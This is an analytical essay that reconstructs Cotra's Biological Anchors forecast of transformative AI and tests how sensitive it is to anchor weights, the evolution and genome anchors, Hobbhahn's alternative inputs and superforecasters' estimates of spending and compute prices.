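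The adjustment removes about 30% of the lifetime distribution, about 10% of the short horizon distribution, and less than 5% of each of the other four distributions. An anchor that loses a lot of probability also becomes less credible, but scaling its distribution back up hides the loss, so Cotra accounts for the lower credibility by hand when she chooses the weights.

Cotra describes the loss as almost a factor of two against the lifetime anchor, but a 30% loss justifies cutting its weight only by a factor of about 1.4. A final weight of 5% would then correspond to about 7% before the adjustment, or nearly 10% if she did cut it by almost a factor of two.

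This reasoning relies on the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. If $30 million to $1 billion of computation could have produced a transformative model in 2020, then AI companies and the inputs to their research were vastly underpriced. The technology would also have had to improve very abruptly. Cotra estimates that AI models would have gone from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the economy to adding hundreds of trillions, with hardly anything in between.

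The absence of a transformative model is good evidence that training runs the size of AlphaStar's aren't enough to produce one, but much weaker evidence about runs a hundred or a thousand times larger. A company won't pay $1 billion for a model unless it has reason to think the model will work, and in 2020 nobody had tried a training run anywhere near that size. Cotra's adjustment partly allows for this, since it shrinks as the runs get more expensive.

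Developers have since tried much larger training runs. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, according to Epoch AI, and did not transform the economy. Cotra had kept about a third of the probability at that level.

Figures in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* suggest that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year. Starting from roughly 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3, that rate would give about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026. Cotra had put more than 80% of her probability on TAI needing more compute than that. These runs also used better algorithms than her estimates assume, so their failure to produce TAI is even stronger evidence that the methods of 2020 could not have produced it with the same compute.

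So Cotra was right to doubt that a run of this size would be enough, and if anything she removed too little probability. The evidence is not conclusive, because her anchors describe the minimum computation needed by a developer who already has suitable data and training environments, and a large run can fail without them.

### A rough decomposition of the 2036 figure

Each anchor contributes its weight multiplied by the share of its distribution that falls within the compute available by 2036. The table below is a reconstruction that treats each distribution as log-normal, meaning a bell curve on a scale of orders of magnitude.

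Before Cotra's adjustment, the lifetime anchor's curve has a median of 10²⁷ FLOP and a standard deviation of 3.6 orders of magnitude. With that spread, the adjustment removes 30% of the probability, as she reports, and raises the median to about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. I chose standard deviations of 3.5 for each neural network anchor, 2.5 for the genome anchor and 5 for the evolution anchor because they give totals close to the model's.

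| Contribution in percentage points | 2028 | 2030 | 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
| Short horizon neural network | 2.6 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| Medium horizon neural network | 0.7 | 1.3 | 5.2 |
| Genome, long horizon and evolution combined | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| Reconstructed total | 5.5 | 8.0 | 19.7 |
| Cotra's model | 5.2 | 7.7 | 17.4 |

By 2036, about 77% of the lifetime distribution is within reach, compared with 43% of the short horizon distribution and 17% of the medium. The lifetime and short horizon anchors together supply just under two thirds of the total probability. Their share is larger in earlier years. In 2028 it is about five sixths, and the lifetime anchor alone supplies more than a third of the total, despite its weight of 5%.

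The reconstructed total for 2036 is about two percentage points too high. Lowering the estimate of affordable compute by half an order of magnitude would more than remove the difference, and that estimate is uncertain by at least that much.

The result also depends on the spread of the neural network anchors. With a standard deviation of 3.5, the adjustment removes only 5% of the short horizon distribution, but Cotra reports about 10%. A standard deviation of about 4.5 matches her figure. Using that value and a slightly wider genome distribution raises the total probability to 22% and lowers the share from the lifetime and short horizon anchors to 56%. When scaled down to the model's 17%, both versions give about 3 percentage points from the lifetime anchor, 7 or 8 from the short horizon anchor, 5 from the medium horizon anchor and 2 from the other three combined.

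With the weights held fixed, the adjustment for already affordable compute lowers the 2036 probability by about one percentage point. It lowers the 2028 probability by about two points, a large change when the total is only 5.5%. Removing all probability below 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, to reflect training runs since 2020, would lower the 2036 probability by slightly less than one more point.

Alexander writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that the model's estimates barely change if only the medium horizon anchor is kept. In the reconstruction, this is roughly true for 2036, when that anchor alone gives 17% and the full mixture gives 19.7%, but not for 2028, when they give 2.5% and 5.5%.

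## Why do the evolution and genome anchors add so little before 2036?

The evolution anchor adds little because its median training requirement is almost ten orders of magnitude above what a developer could reach in 2036. The genome anchor needs far less computation, even less than the medium horizon anchor, but it has only a third of that anchor's weight and a narrower distribution. In the reconstruction, the genome anchor adds about 1.3 percentage points to the 2036 figure, the long horizon anchor 0.4 and the evolution anchor 0.3. These three anchors, together with the 10% that Cotra reserves for the possibility that no anchor is right, have 45% of the weight.

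### The evolution anchor

The evolution anchor is the hypothesis that training is a search that takes about as much computation as natural selection, the only process known to have produced human-level intelligence. On this hypothesis, the search starts from something like a few dozen randomly connected nerve cells, and human ingenuity does very little to reduce the computation it takes.

Cotra multiplies three numbers:

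**10¹⁶ seconds × 10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second per animal = 10⁴¹ FLOP**

Nearly all animals have neurons, so the first nervous systems probably appeared around the time animals split from other organisms with complex cells, about 600 million years ago. That is 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which she rounds to 10¹⁶.

The animals in the formula are nematodes, which are tiny worms. Between 10²⁰ and 10²² of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, so Cotra assigns each worm roughly 10,000 FLOP per second, or 10²⁵ for all of them together. Today's seven billion humans come close to that total, at about 7 × 10²⁴, but humans have been numerous only very recently. Animals with tiny nervous systems have probably been about as common throughout evolutionary history as they are now, so she treats the average ancestor as a nematode.

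Her distribution around 10⁴¹ FLOP is very wide. It combines her uncertainty about the three numbers with a further left-skewed spread of about five orders of magnitude, so the probability falls slowly towards smaller amounts of computation. A developer could use 10⁴¹ FLOP in several ways. The model might be a hundred times larger than in the neural network anchors, be smaller but need far more data, or grow during training as brains grew over evolutionary history.

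Cotra expects that researchers could do better than evolution. The size of an animal population depends on how many animals a habitat can support, which may be far more than a search for intelligence needs. Reproductive success is also a noisy measure of ability, and a developer could design more accurate tests. She moved the lifetime anchor's median up by three orders of magnitude, so moving the evolution anchor's median down would have been natural.

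She left the median unchanged, partly to keep the report simple, since she had spent less time on this hypothesis than on any other. Her estimate may also be too low, because it leaves out the precursors of neurons, and because simulating the DNA of the smallest early animals might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. Some machine learning researchers would argue that even evolution's computation is too little. Lowering the median by several orders of magnitude would also have put it below the long horizon anchor's 10³⁸ FLOP, which is odd for a hypothesis that assumes less efficient training. She calls leaving the median in place "an easy fudge" to make up for what she might have missed.

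Cotra gave an 80% chance that a training run on the scale of the long horizon anchor or smaller would be enough for transformative AI, and a 90% chance that one on the scale of evolution would be. The evolution anchor's 10% weight is the difference between these two estimates.

By 2036 a developer could reach the equivalent of about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is 9.7 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor's median. A symmetrical bell curve with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude has 2.6% of its probability below that level. Since the anchor has a 10% weight, it would add about a quarter of a percentage point to the forecast. The distribution's left skew raises that figure slightly. The most skewed bell curve with the same standard deviation has about 6% of its probability below that level, which would add 0.6 points in total. Adding a full point would require 10%.

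### The genome anchor

A genome is a compact set of instructions for building a much larger brain. Evolution searched among genomes, and there are far fewer possible genomes than possible brains. The genome anchor assumes that AI researchers could use a similar shortcut.

The human genome has about three billion base pairs. Each base pair can take one of four values, so a byte can record four of them and the genome fits into 750 million bytes. Cotra uses 750 million as the number of parameters. The model performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, as in the neural network anchors. The effective horizon is between 1 and 32 subjective years, because the hypothesis concerns abilities that evolution selected for over generations, such as learning quickly. The middle of that range on a logarithmic scale is about five and a half years, or 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds.

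Her median then corresponds to this calculation:

**10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second × 1.7 × 10⁸ seconds × 1.8 × 10⁹ examples = 3 × 10³³ FLOP**

The number of examples here, a little over two per parameter, is inferred from the median. Using the constants from Cotra's video-game calculation would give about ten times as many examples and raise the requirement to roughly 4 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which would halve the anchor's contribution in 2036.

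Either way, the genome anchor requires much less compute than the long horizon anchor, which differs mainly in its number of parameters. A typical neural network that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second has about 400,000 times as many parameters as the genome has bytes, so it needs about 30,000 times as many examples.

Read literally, the genome anchor hypothesis is that researchers starting in 2020 could design a transformative model with only 750 million parameters in about two to five years. Cotra is quite sceptical. Each parameter in an ordinary network takes part in perhaps 1 to 100 operations per step, while each parameter in this model would need to take part in millions. Designing it would be closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning, and would probably require researchers either to understand how genes direct the growth of a brain or to invent something equally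 good. If there were an easy way to get strong results from so few parameters, researchers would probably already be using it, because it saves so much computation. Gradient descent also might not work on such a design.

The hypothesis can also be read more loosely, as a guess about training data. A transformative model could be an ordinary large network that learns mostly from short examples. The genome would then indicate how many long examples it also needs. Evolution could pass on only what fits in the genome, so there may not be much to learn over horizons of years. Cotra finds this reading more plausible, but she doesn't think the genome is a much better guide to the number of long examples than the alternatives.

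Cotra also gives evidence against both readings. A mouse's genome is about the same size as a human's, but its brain is far smaller. In her earlier example, training an ordinary network somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain to pick up new video games costs about $200 million. If the model needed only one example for each of 750 million parameters, training would take 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP. Cotra puts the cost at $2.25 million, though her inputs multiply out to $2.7 million. By 2020 researchers had tried this kind of learning in various ways, but no attempt had produced a model that could master complex new skills over several subjective minutes.

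If the hypothesis were right, somebody should have managed it for a few million dollars, so the failure counts against the anchor. But money may not have been the only obstacle, because a developer would also have needed a large and varied collection of games to train on. Her weight of 10% seems reasonable on this evidence.

The weight is also the main reason the anchor adds less than the medium horizon anchor. With a weight of 30%, it would add about four percentage points by 2036 instead of 1.3. Cotra also assumes slower algorithmic progress for this anchor, which lowers its contribution by about half a percentage point.

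The genome anchor's narrow distribution explains most of the remaining difference. Cotra starts from one well-established figure for the size of the genome and allows about three orders of magnitude on either side. The parameter count for the neural network anchors depends on an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, which is much less certain. Uncertainty about how data requirements grow with model size also matters less for the genome anchor, because 750 million parameters is close to the size of networks that researchers had already trained.

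If the genome anchor's distribution were as wide as the neural network anchors', it would add 2.1 points by 2036. Widening the distribution has a much larger effect in earlier years, when affordable compute is further from the median. In 2028, it would raise the anchor's contribution from about 0.1 points to 0.5.

### The long horizon anchor

For the long horizon anchor, Cotra's central figures are 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, 3 × 10⁷ seconds per example and about 6 × 10¹⁴ examples. These multiply to 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, close to her reported median of 10³⁸.

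She describes one form such training could take, in which a developer puts many copies of a model into a rich simulated world, lets them compete and cooperate for several subjective years at a time, and then adjusts the model according to how well they did. The rivalry is meant to favour general intelligence, as it may have done among our ancestors. OpenAI had tried something similar on a very small scale, with two teams of simulated players inventing new strategies over many games of hide-and-seek. Alternatively, a model might spend a few subjective years, perhaps a few hours of real time, trying to prove a theorem or write a novel before a person judged the result.

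Cotra calls this anchor a "naive default" that leans towards caution. It assumes that today's kind of network is good enough, that data requirements grow roughly as they have so far, and that nobody finds a way to shorten the training examples. If a run of this size still failed, she thinks the likely reasons would be that training methods get stuck on poor solutions however much computation they have, or that the estimates are too low, for example because the brain does far more computation than she thinks. She doesn't see a strong reason to expect either. She gives an 80% probability that a run of this size or smaller would be enough. She thinks someone could defend a probability of one third, but she can't see how anyone would get much lower.

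Cotra's confidence in the anchor adds little to the probability by 2036. A developer would have to close a gap of 6.7 orders of magnitude. Using the shortest examples in the range, which are 12 days long, closes 1.5 of them. To close the rest, the model would have to be about 800 times smaller than Cotra's median, so it would perform only about an eightieth of the computation she estimates for the human brain. A network that small might be transformative, but it would be strange if it also needed such long examples. In the reconstruction, 2.7% of the distribution is within reach, which adds 0.4 percentage points to the probability.

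Evidence since 2020 makes horizons of years look less likely. Alexander argues in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that most human projects take less than a year or can be divided into parts that do. An AI company gets its work done even though few of its employees may stay longer than a year. Alexander also cites a guess by the AI Futures team, a forecasting group, that AI systems will need to handle tasks of a few weeks to a few months before they can seriously speed up their own development. Like METR's results, this guess is about the length of tasks, not of training examples, and weeks to months would still fall within the range Cotra calls long.

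### The possibility that none of the anchors is right

Cotra gives a 10% chance that even as much computation as evolution used would be too little. She thinks someone could defend 25%, but she doesn't see how anyone could defend 50% or more.

She gives a low figure mainly because AI had already achieved so much with so little computation. The nervous systems in the evolution anchor perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so they would match the computation of AlphaStar's entire training run in a hundredth of a second. If training took as much computation as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably something like tiny jellyfish. The mismatch between capability and computation looks even greater for later models such as GPT-4, whose training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or two seconds of evolution.

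Cotra argues that experts' doubts about machine learning leading to transformative AI don't justify a figure higher than 10%, because those experts are almost never thinking about a training run nearly twenty orders of magnitude larger than anyone could afford. Even if they are right about every run that is feasible in their lifetimes, the evolution anchor could still be enough.

The model treats this 10% as a case where TAI doesn't arrive this century, but that doesn't affect the forecast for 2036, because any requirement above the evolution anchor would be out of reach by then anyway. The 10% lowers the early forecast only by taking weight from anchors that require less compute.

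### Criticisms of the evolution anchor

Most criticisms of the evolution anchor would raise its training requirement, which would lower the probability by 2036. The effect would be small, because the anchor adds only about 0.3 percentage points, and even removing it from the sum would lower the total by no more than that.

In 2023, Ahuja and Schmidt collected the main criticisms of the evolution anchor and made their own estimate in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*. One common objection is that Cotra counts only the computation done inside nervous systems. A developer who wanted to rerun evolution would also have to simulate the environment animals evolved in, including weather, food and predators. Jennifer Lin adds that the developer would need simulated bodies to connect the brains to that environment, and would have to search as wide a range of brain designs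 as evolution did. Lin thinks the simulation could account for a significant share of the total computation, but doesn't say how much.

The computation needed to simulate the world depends almost entirely on how detailed that world has to be. Nuño Sempere suggested two possible comparisons, the computer game Minecraft and a simulation of the Earth's atmosphere. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running the hardware for these over the whole span of evolution would take about 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, respectively. Even the atmosphere simulation would increase Cotra's 10⁴¹ FLOP by only a few trillionths.

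At the other extreme, a blogger who writes as Meandering Moose calculated that simulating life atom by atom would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. This assumes 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other organisms and their surroundings, and one FLOP per atom per second for 10¹⁶ seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt object that one FLOP per atom per second is almost certainly too low and that the factor of a million is arbitrary. They spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed simulated world that could still produce intelligence, and made little progress.

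The missing environment could also matter for the genome and long horizon anchors, since a model that learns over subjective years may need a rich simulated world. Those two anchors add about 1.7 percentage points by 2036, so losing them would also lower the forecast only slightly.

Another objection is that human evolution may have been unusually lucky. Intelligent observers can only find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, so its appearance on Earth doesn't show that evolution usually succeeds. A developer might have to repeat the process many times, which Ege Erdil estimated could raise the compute requirement by up to six orders of magnitude. Erdil also gave a reason to make no adjustment. In one model, such lucky steps would be spread fairly evenly through evolutionary history, with the last about 300 million years ago, while the abilities that matter for general intelligence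 seem to have developed within the past 10 million years.

### Estimating evolution's computation from sunlight

Erdil also proposed estimating evolution's computation from the energy available on Earth, which is about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit, known as Landauer's limit. If the Earth were as cold as space, the available energy could erase at most 10⁴⁷ bits a year. Erdil reduces this by about 11 orders of magnitude because the Earth is warmer, one FLOP takes many erasures, real systems are far less efficient than the limit, and living things use only a little of the energy. Over a billion years, this leaves 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Alexander also gives 10⁴⁵ as the evolution anchor in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, although Cotra's median is 10⁴¹.

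Ahuja and Schmidt replace Landauer's limit with the efficiency of a human being. They calculate how many FLOP a person's brain performs for each joule that the brain or the whole body uses, and apply that rate to the Earth's energy. They treat the result as an upper bound, because a person probably turns energy into computation more efficiently than the average patch of sunlit ground. The bound is 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the whole body and 6 × 10⁴⁰ using the brain alone. Their best guesses are much lower, at 2 × 10³⁷ and 9 × 10³⁷. These are the right figures to compare with Cotra's median, and both are more than three orders of magnitude below it.

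Their results are hard to reproduce from the method they describe. A person runs on about 100 joules per second, so a brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second gets about 10¹³ FLOP from each joule. The Earth's energy over a billion years comes to 4 × 10³³ joules, which at this rate gives 4 × 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Dividing by 1,000 to account for energy that living things never used still leaves 4 × 10⁴³ FLOP, well above their upper bound. One possible explanation is that they subtracted Erdil's allowance for inefficient physical systems even though the human rate already includes it. They posted the work as an unpolished draft and call the conversion from energy to FLOP "very weird".

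The next table shows how much each estimate would matter if it replaced Cotra's median and nothing else changed. For 2100, it assumes that a developer spends 1% of American GDP, or about $2.2 trillion, that compute costs a millionth of its 2020 price, and that algorithms have improved by five orders of magnitude, the most Cotra allows for any anchor. The developer would then have the equivalent of about 3 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

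| Estimate used as the evolution anchor's median | FLOP | Percentage points added by 2036 | Percentage points added by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guess from the body | 2 × 10³⁷ | 1.2 | 7.4 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, best guess from the brain | 9 × 10³⁷ | 0.9 | 7.0 |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, upper bound from the body | 2 × 10⁴⁰ | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Cotra | 10⁴¹ | 0.3 | 4.6 |
| Erdil, from Landauer's limit | 10⁴⁵ | less than 0.1 | 1.9 |
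| Cotra's estimate with the largest adjustment for luck | 10⁴⁷ | less than 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Meandering Moose, atom by atom | 10⁶⁰ | 0 | 0 |

Using even the lower of Ahuja and Schmidt's best guesses would raise the 2036 figure by less than one percentage point. Using the lowest number in their results, a lower bound of 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP, would raise it by a little under two points.

The choice matters more by 2100, because affordable compute is then close to the anchor's median. Erdil's estimate would lower the model's 78% by nearly three percentage points, and Ahuja and Schmidt's lower best guess would raise it by about as much. The anchor matters most to people who treat it as an upper limit on the compute needed, and who argue that AI will probably arrive this century because developers will eventually have as much computation as evolution did. That argument would fail if a developer also had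 to simulate the world atom by atom, but the forecast for 2036 would drop by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

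## How far do the weights control the figure for 2036?

Changing only the weights could plausibly halve the 2036 figure or raise it by about 70%. The reconstruction gives about 20% with Cotra's weights, about 10% with other weights she calls defensible, and about 34% with the most aggressive weights Marius Hobbhahn proposes. The disputed values of the other inputs, especially the size of the network and the money available to train it, change the figure even more.

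### What a point of weight is worth

Because the forecast is a weighted sum, the effect of moving weight between two anchors is easy to calculate:

**Change in the forecast = weight moved × (chance the new anchor is affordable − chance the old anchor is affordable)**

By 2036 those chances are about 77% for the lifetime anchor, 43% for the short horizon anchor, 17% for the medium, 13% for the genome and just under 3% for both the long horizon and evolution anchors. Moving one percentage point of weight from the evolution anchor to the short horizon anchor therefore raises the forecast by 0.4 points, and moving it to the lifetime anchor instead raises it by 0.74. Moving a point from the medium to the short horizon anchor adds only 0.26. Moving a point between the long horizon and evolution anchors changes almost nothing, so disagreement about whether training needs 10³⁸ or 10⁴¹ FLOP barely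 affects the forecast for 2036.

The weights also limit how high the forecast can go. The three hypotheses with the lowest medians (lifetime, short horizon and genome) have a combined weight of 35%, so they could add at most 35 percentage points to the 2036 figure, even if developers were certain to be able to afford the training compute for all three by then. In the reconstruction they add about 14.

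Putting the whole 90% on the short horizon anchor would give a forecast of about 39% for 2036, below the 45% in Cotra's aggressive version. Changing the weights alone could raise the forecast to 45% only if the lifetime anchor got a large share, which few people would accept.

### Two sets of weights with everything else fixed

The simplest alternative is to weight the six anchors equally. Giving each 15%, and leaving 10% for the possibility that none is right, raises the 2036 figure from 19.7% to 23.4%. The lifetime anchor accounts for all of the increase, because tripling its weight adds 7.7 points. The short and medium horizon anchors together contribute nearly five points less, and the genome anchor contributes a little under one point more.

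Cotra tried equal weights and told Filan that the result "didn't look super duper different" from her final forecast, and that she would have been nervous if it had. She said that the similarity was mostly in the median and the probability for the next 30 years, and that the probabilities for the next five and ten years were quite different.

The reconstruction shows the same pattern. Equal weights raise the 2030 figure from 8% to 11.5%, but raise the 2050 figure by only about one percentage point. The extra weight on the lifetime anchor makes little difference by 2050 because developers can by then also afford much of the range of compute covered by the short and medium horizon anchors. The greater sensitivity in early years is a problem for the forecast's original purpose, because Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy cared more about those years, although the median was the result she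 trusted most.

In her other check, she kept only the three neural network anchors and weighted them equally. This works better for early dates. The reconstruction gives 19.1% for 2036, almost the same as with her own weights, because the short horizon anchor's weight rises from 20% to 30%, which offsets the loss of the lifetime anchor.

Hobbhahn's aggressive weights have a much larger effect, raising the 2036 figure to about 34% with no other change. They put 16% on the lifetime anchor and 40% on the short horizon anchor, compared with Cotra's 5% and 20%. The medium horizon anchor falls to 20%, the long horizon anchor to 10%, evolution to 3% and the genome to 1%. Cotra's weights would also give about 34% if developers could reach a hundred times as much compute in 2036 as she assumed.

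Scaling these totals down to match Cotra's model gives about 21% for equal weights and 30% for Hobbhahn's.

### How Cotra chose the weights

Cotra set the weights in two steps. She first judged that there was a 90% chance that the evolution anchor or one requiring less compute would work, and an 80% chance that the long horizon anchor or one requiring less compute would. The difference gave the evolution anchor a weight of 10%.

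Cotra then divided the 80% among the other five anchors. She chose weights for the four that require the least compute, which came to 65%, and the long horizon anchor got the remaining 15%. Two of the six weights are therefore remainders. If she had given the medium horizon anchor more weight, the long horizon anchor would have lost weight even without any new argument against it.

She considers the first step firmer than the second, which she calls "more debatable and dependent on intuitive priors". The 2036 figure depends mostly on the second step, because most of the probability comes from anchors well below the long-horizon anchor.

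Cotra divided the 80% by starting from the long horizon anchor and asking how plausible it was to reject one of its assumptions, such as the need for direct practice at tasks lasting months or years.

Some people had argued to Cotra that a machine could learn about as efficiently as a child, which would support the lifetime anchor. They suggested that a well-designed curriculum would teach a model the basics quickly, after which it could learn in its own way, more efficiently than by gradient descent. She told Filan that she did not find these stories convincing but gave some credence to the judgement of the people telling them, so the anchor's 5% weight partly reflects their opinions. Somebody who respected those people more could easily double it. Taking the extra weight from the medium horizon anchor would add three percentage points to the 2036 figure.

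Cotra describes two alternative sets of weights that she could see somebody defending. The first raises the probability that even evolution's computation would be too little from 10% to 25%. If the weights on all the anchors shrink in proportion, the 2036 figure falls from 19.7% to 16.4%. The second gives about a one-third chance that the long horizon anchor, or one that needs less computation, would work. If the weight taken from those anchors goes to the evolution anchor, the figure falls to just under 10%.

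That second alternative matters because Open Philanthropy originally asked whether the probability by 2036 was at least 10%. A person could accept all of Cotra's estimates of prices, budgets and algorithms, choose weights that she considers defensible, and get a probability below 10%. Both of her alternatives lower the early probability. She doesn't give a corresponding upper limit on the weight someone could defend putting on the anchors that require the least compute, and she and Hobbhahn disagree about how high that weight could be.

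### Hobbhahn's rerun

In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Hobbhahn reran Cotra's model with three sets of inputs: his best guess for the model, a deliberately aggressive set, and a personal forecast that allowed for things the model leaves out, such as wars, pandemics and unknown unknowns.

| | Cotra (2020) | Hobbhahn, best guess | Hobbhahn, aggressive | Hobbhahn, personal |
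|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
| Medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Genome | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Evolution | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
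| Computation per second, relative to a brain | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times | 0.6 times |
| Year the probability reaches 10% | 2032 | 2025 | before 2025 | 2028 |
| Year it reaches 50% | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |
| Year it reaches 75% | 2085 | 2052 | 2038 | 2058 |
| Reconstructed 2036 figure if only the weights change | 20% | 25% | 34% | 27% |

His arguments about the weights mostly concern the anchors that require a lot of compute. He thinks gradient descent is far more efficient than natural selection, and that developers can skip much of evolution's work by building human knowledge into their systems. He also sees no good reason why the number of bytes in a genome should predict the number of parameters in a neural network. The effect of removing weight from the evolution and genome anchors depends on where that weight goes. If it all went to the long horizon anchor, the early forecast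 would not rise by much. His best guess spreads it over the other four anchors, which raises the 2036 figure by only about five points.

The bigger changes are to other assumptions. Hobbhahn's aggressive version assumes that a transformative model performs a tenth as much computation per second as a brain, whereas Cotra assumes ten times as much. He argues that human brains had to learn from little data and could not train in parallel, so they may be larger than a machine with plenty of data would need to be.

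A model a hundred times smaller also has a hundred times fewer parameters, so under Cotra's training formula it needs about 40 times fewer examples. Training it therefore takes about 4,000 times less compute, or 3.6 orders of magnitude. If Cotra's weights stay the same, this change alone raises the reconstructed 2036 figure from 20% to about 41%.

Hobbhahn also thinks algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed. She based her estimate on image classifiers, and he believes progress on transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, has been quicker. He also thinks she missed the progress that comes from software that helps programs make better use of AI chips, and from AI itself, which was starting to help with tasks such as finding faster ways to multiply matrices. His aggressive rate alone would raise the 2036 figure to between 28% and 30%, depending on how soon the gains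 level off.

With the new weights, the smaller model and the faster algorithms together, the reconstruction gives about 67% for 2036. This is close to Hobbhahn's own aggressive forecast, which reaches 50% in 2032 and 75% in 2038. The new weights contribute about 14 of the 47 extra percentage points, or less than a third, whether one changes them before or after the other inputs.

The weights account for a larger share of the shift in the very earliest dates. In the reconstruction, the aggressive weights alone bring forward the year when the probability reaches 10% by about four years, from 2031 to 2027. The full aggressive version brings it forward by at least seven years.

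Hobbhahn warns readers not to take the weights in his personal forecast too literally, because he adjusted them to cover considerations that the model leaves out. This is a general problem with treating the weights as evidence, since someone who expects TAI soon for unrelated reasons can always get an early date by moving weight to the short horizon anchor. Hobbhahn says that he collected his disagreements first and only then saw that, on balance, they shortened the forecast. One of them, slower hardware progress, lengthened it, but he later withdrew it because he had measured chips at a higher numerical precision than machine learning normally uses. By the end of 2023 he considered even his aggressive version too conservative.

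### Keeping the weights and changing the rest

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the opposite test, replacing some of the inputs to Cotra's model but keeping its anchors and weights. The new inputs came from the institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters (people with unusually good records in earlier forecasting competitions) and 89 experts predicted various risks to humanity. Some of the tournament's questions resembled inputs to the model, and Hadshar substituted the superforecasters' median answers.

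| Input | Cotra (2020) | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar at the start | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Years for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 | 4.1 |
| Cost of the largest training run at the start | $1 billion | $35 million |
| Years for that cost to double | 2–2.5 | 8.4 |
| Years for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2–3.5 | 1.6 |

The chance that a transformative model would be affordable fell from about 8% to about 3% by 2030, from 46% to 20% by 2050, and from 78% to 60% by 2100. The median moved to about 2090. Hadshar also ran the model with the most aggressive and most conservative inputs from a 90% confidence interval around the superforecasters' medians. The results ranged from 1% to 6% for 2030 and from 7% to 32% for 2050, so even the aggressive inputs left every figure below Cotra's.

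To forecast spending, Cotra asked how much a company would pay for a transformative model and worked backwards, while many superforecasters took the cost of existing training runs and multiplied it by a modest factor. Cotra also expected the most expensive training run to be for an unreleased model, at two to eight times the cost of the public ones.

Some of the other gaps come from the wording of the questions. The tournament's question about prices used a chip's retail price at launch, which leaves out the efficiency gains specific to machine learning that Cotra included in her forecast of falling prices. Its question about algorithmic progress covered only image classification, where she expected faster progress than on a transformative task. Hadshar adjusted for this last difference, and the results hardly changed.

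Hadshar finds that the growth rate of spending explains more of the overall difference than any other input, followed by the rate at which compute gets cheaper. For 2036, the starting budget matters even more. The superforecasters' largest training run costs about $87 million in 2036, roughly 500 times less than Cotra's $45 billion. The lower starting budget accounts for a factor of 29 and the slower growth for a factor of 18. By the end of the century, the growth rates have compounded for much longer, so the starting budget matters comparatively little.

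In the reconstruction, the superforecasters' spending figures alone would cut the 2036 probability from 20% to between 6% and 7%. The slower fall in prices they expect would cut it a little more, but the faster algorithmic progress they expect brings it back up to about 9%. The same method gives 3% for 2030, which matches Hadshar's result.

With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives about a 35% probability of TAI by 2070, whereas their own median probability, in a survey after the tournament, was 3.75%. They would probably have rejected the anchors too, but the tournament had no question about how much computation a transformative model would need. Hadshar points out that the results are very sensitive to this requirement, and that if it is low enough, even the superforecasters' inputs are compatible with TAI arriving very soon.

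The next table uses the reconstruction for 2036 to combine the different weights and inputs. The last column includes only Hobbhahn's smaller model and faster algorithms and assumes that algorithmic progress does not level off before 2036.

| Weights | Cotra's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Hobbhahn's aggressive inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third chance for long horizon or cheaper | 10% | 4% | 25% |
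| Cotra's | 20% | 9% | 53% |
| Equal | 23% | 12% | 52% |
| Hobbhahn's aggressive | 34% | 18% | 67% |

The weights affect the figure for 2036 less than the other inputs do, at least over the range that these critics propose. Changing only the weights in Cotra's forecast gives figures from 10% to 34%, while changing only the other inputs gives figures from 9% to 53%. But the weights can offset a large disagreement about spending. Combining the superforecasters' small budgets with Hobbhahn's aggressive weights gives 18%, close to Cotra's own figure.

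The aggressive weights double the figure when compute is scarce but raise it by only about a quarter when compute is plentiful. If developers have enough compute to meet the requirements of most of the anchors, it matters less which anchor is right.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* argues that the choice of anchor matters little compared with exponential terms such as algorithmic progress. This is truer of the median date than of the forecast for 2036. The median compute requirements for the short and long horizon anchors are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that developers would take about 18 years to cross at the rates Cotra assumed. If training compute, adjusted for better algorithms, grew tenfold every year, they would cross it in seven. Faster growth makes the choice of anchor matter less over a few decades, but a forecast for one early year can still depend heavily on it.

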